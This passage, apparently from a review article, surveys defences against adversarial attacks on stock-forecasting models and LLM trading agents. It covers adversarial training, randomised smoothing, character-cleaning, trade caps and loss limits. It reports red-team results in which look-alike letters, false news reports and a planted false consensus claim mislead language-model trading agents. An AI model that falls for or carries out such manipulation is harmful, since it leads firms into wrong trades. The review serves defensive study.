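where ‖w‖ is the overall size of the last layer's weights. The second loss is harder to bring to zero, because the forecast has to be right by a wider margin. Training minimises a weighted sum of both losses, plus a penalty on large weights.

The table gives directional accuracy on two sets of US stocks.

| Training method | 88 stocks, tested on late 2015 | 50 stocks, tested on 2016 |
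|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 54.90% | 51.94% |
| With random perturbations | 55.08% | 52.43% |
| With adversarial perturbations | 57.20% | 53.05% |

Random changes helped very little on the first set, so most of the gain there came from the calculated direction, but they produced almost half of the gain on the second. Feng and colleagues left out days when the price moved by less than about half a percent. A live system can't identify those days in advance, so it would probably do worse with any of the three methods.

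The two studies are compatible. Nehemya and colleagues needed the model to withstand a change large enough to work as an attack. Their pattern altered price trends within each five-minute block by up to about half the trends' typical size, and a model that learns to ignore such changes may also ignore real trends. Feng and colleagues could use any perturbation size, so they picked the one that gave the best forecasts on a separate set of past data. Their model also started out overfitted and barely better than guessing, so it had more to gain from a technique that discourages reliance on accidental details.

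Feng and colleagues' adversarially trained model also resisted adversarial examples better than the ordinary model, whose relative loss of accuracy was more than four times as large. However, those examples altered numbers inside the network. An attacker who changes prices might alter those numbers quite differently, and the study did not test this.

Training on one kind of attack may not protect against another. Gallagher and colleagues tested no defences, but they cite image research in which adversarial training helped against single-step attacks and not against iterative ones. Liu, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting*, addressed part of this problem by training a forecaster alongside an attacker that keeps updating its perturbations as the forecaster improves. They report that this training did better than the baseline defences. Their attacker misleads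 the forecast for one series by changing a few others, so a firm facing such an attack would have to check the prices of every stock its model reads, including those it doesn't trade.

### Averaging over random noise

Randomised smoothing can protect a forecaster without retraining it. The system makes many copies of the recent data, adds different random noise to each, and runs the forecaster on all of them. Together, the results form the new forecast. An attacker's small change has less effect because the noisy copies look much the same with or without it.

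Yoon, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting*, proved a limit on that effect for forecasters that predict a range of outcomes. For small perturbations, the limit is approximately

shift in the forecast ≤ K × (size of the perturbation) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and K depends on how widely the smoothed forecasts spread. If they follow a bell curve, K is its standard deviation. The shift is the average distance between matching points of the two forecast ranges, such as their medians or their tenth percentiles.

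Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1% of each price, the smoothed forecasts have a standard deviation of 2%, and an attacker moves 50 prices by 0.1% each. The perturbation's size is about 0.7% by the measure used in Dang-Nhu and colleagues' attack, so the forecast can shift by up to about 1.4%. A system that trades whenever it forecasts a move of 1% could still place a wrong order. The guarantee also doesn't ensure accuracy, since even a useless model that always gave the same forecast would be perfectly robust.

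Yoon and colleagues tested smoothing on exchange rates, road traffic, electricity use and a varied collection of daily series, using the attack that Dang-Nhu and colleagues had developed. In most cases smoothing significantly reduced the error under medium and large attacks, though it sometimes made forecasts slightly worse under small ones. Adding noise to the training data worked better, reducing the error at every attack strength. It also tended to improve ordinary forecasts, as adversarial training did for Feng and colleagues. Only smoothing comes with the mathematical guarantee, but a firm can use both methods.

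The noise in these tests had a standard deviation of half of each value for smoothing and a tenth of each value for training. Share prices typically move by only a percent or two a day, so noise this large could hide the movements a trading system needs to predict. Yoon and colleagues measured error relative to the size of the values, not trading profit. This error can remain low even when a forecast doesn't help predict whether prices will rise or fall. Smoothing also runs the network once for every noisy copy, which may be too slow for high-frequency trading.

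### Choosing a more robust language model

A firm that trades on headlines can also switch to a language model that is harder to fool. In the tests by Rizvani and colleagues, the most robust model, o3, earned less without an attack than FinLLaMA, FinBERT and FinGPT. Robustness and profit depended on different abilities, since correcting foreign letters doesn't help a model judge how a share price will respond to genuine news. The other three models were specially trained on financial text, which may have helped with that judgment but not with correcting letters. Some of the gap in returns may also be luck, because the test covered only one period.

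Taken at face value, the results show that switching from FinBERT to o3 reduces the 14-month return from 19.2% to 16.8%. An average look-alike attack reduces the return by about half a percentage point with o3, compared with 3.7 points with FinBERT. Switching therefore raises the expected return only if the chance of such an attack during the period is above roughly 75%. The character-cleaning module is the better first choice because it protects FinBERT from the same attack without reducing the return. Switching to o3 would be more useful against substitutions that aren't on the module's list, if o3 recognises those as well.

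### Limiting each trade

A firm that can't reliably recognise false information can still limit the size of the trades that follow. Wang and Saxena found that 95% of successful attacks changed the trading agent's action, while the rest changed only the number of shares. A cap on position size therefore wouldn't prevent most wrong decisions, but it would reduce the losses from them. If the firm allowed only $2,000 for a trade based on unconfirmed news, instead of the roughly $16,000 the agent spent in their backtest, a 5% fall in the price would cost $100 instead of $800.

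The cap reduces the profit from true reports in the same proportion. It should also apply to the total holding, because otherwise eight false reports could build the same $16,000 position. Wang and Saxena suggest a flexible cap that allows larger trades when prices, technical indicators and other sources support a report. They built an example but published no results for it.

Human approval gives a firm time to look for a denial or a second source. For the daily system that Rizvani and colleagues built, the delay might barely reduce profit, because the system waits until the next morning to trade anyway. A system that forecasts the next five minutes would miss much of the expected price move while waiting for approval. Approval also works only if the reviewer can see what went wrong. A reviewer who sees a positive headline with a very negative score may suspect hidden text, but a price that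 is wrong by 4 cents looks normal.

### Why a profitable account can hide an attack

A loss limit stops a system from trading once the account has lost a set amount. It is most useful against large, rapid losses, such as the 61% loss that false records of holdings caused in *TradeTrap*. The limit must get its prices from a separate source, because an attacker who controls the main feed could hide a real loss or fake one that halts trading.

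A loss limit isn't triggered when an attack only reduces a profit. After an average look-alike attack, the owner of the FinBERT system would still see a return of about 15.5%, with no record of what the system would have earned from the original headlines. Rizvani and colleagues note that even an owner who noticed lower profits would struggle to tell an attack from ordinary market behaviour. If a strategy's annual return normally varies by ten percentage points up or down, a shortfall of less than four points is within the normal range.

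To detect attacks, a firm could compare trades instead of profits. After the market closes, it could rerun the day's decisions using cleaned headlines and a second price feed, then investigate any order that changes. This would add no delay to trading, but the firm would have to store the original data and pay for the second feed. None of the studies described here tested this defence.

### Attackers who know about the defence

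Most of these tests used an attack designed for an undefended system. Nehemya and colleagues assumed the attacker couldn't adapt, but called this assumption unrealistic. An attacker who obtained the retrained forecaster could calculate a new pattern for it, so the 70% fooling rate may be too low. Rizvani and colleagues tested their cleaning module only on the substitutions it was built to reverse.

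The guarantee for randomised smoothing covers every sufficiently small perturbation, including one from an attacker who knows the model, the method and the amount of noise. A firm still has to decide how large a perturbation it needs to withstand.

In Wang and Saxena's one test with an informed attacker, the attacker knew that a team of agents debated before trading and added a false claim that the analysts had already agreed to sell. On six stocks, this raised the attack's success rate from 97% to 100% against the team and from 83% to 100% against a single agent, so the claim was persuasive in general, not just to agents that debate.

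The debate was already a weak defence. Wang and Saxena did not repeat the test on the hierarchical team, which was much more resistant. Even without adapting the attack, they changed 20% of that team's actions with a one-sided selection of evidence, but only 3% with invented technical indicators. An attacker who knew the team's design would probably start with selective evidence.
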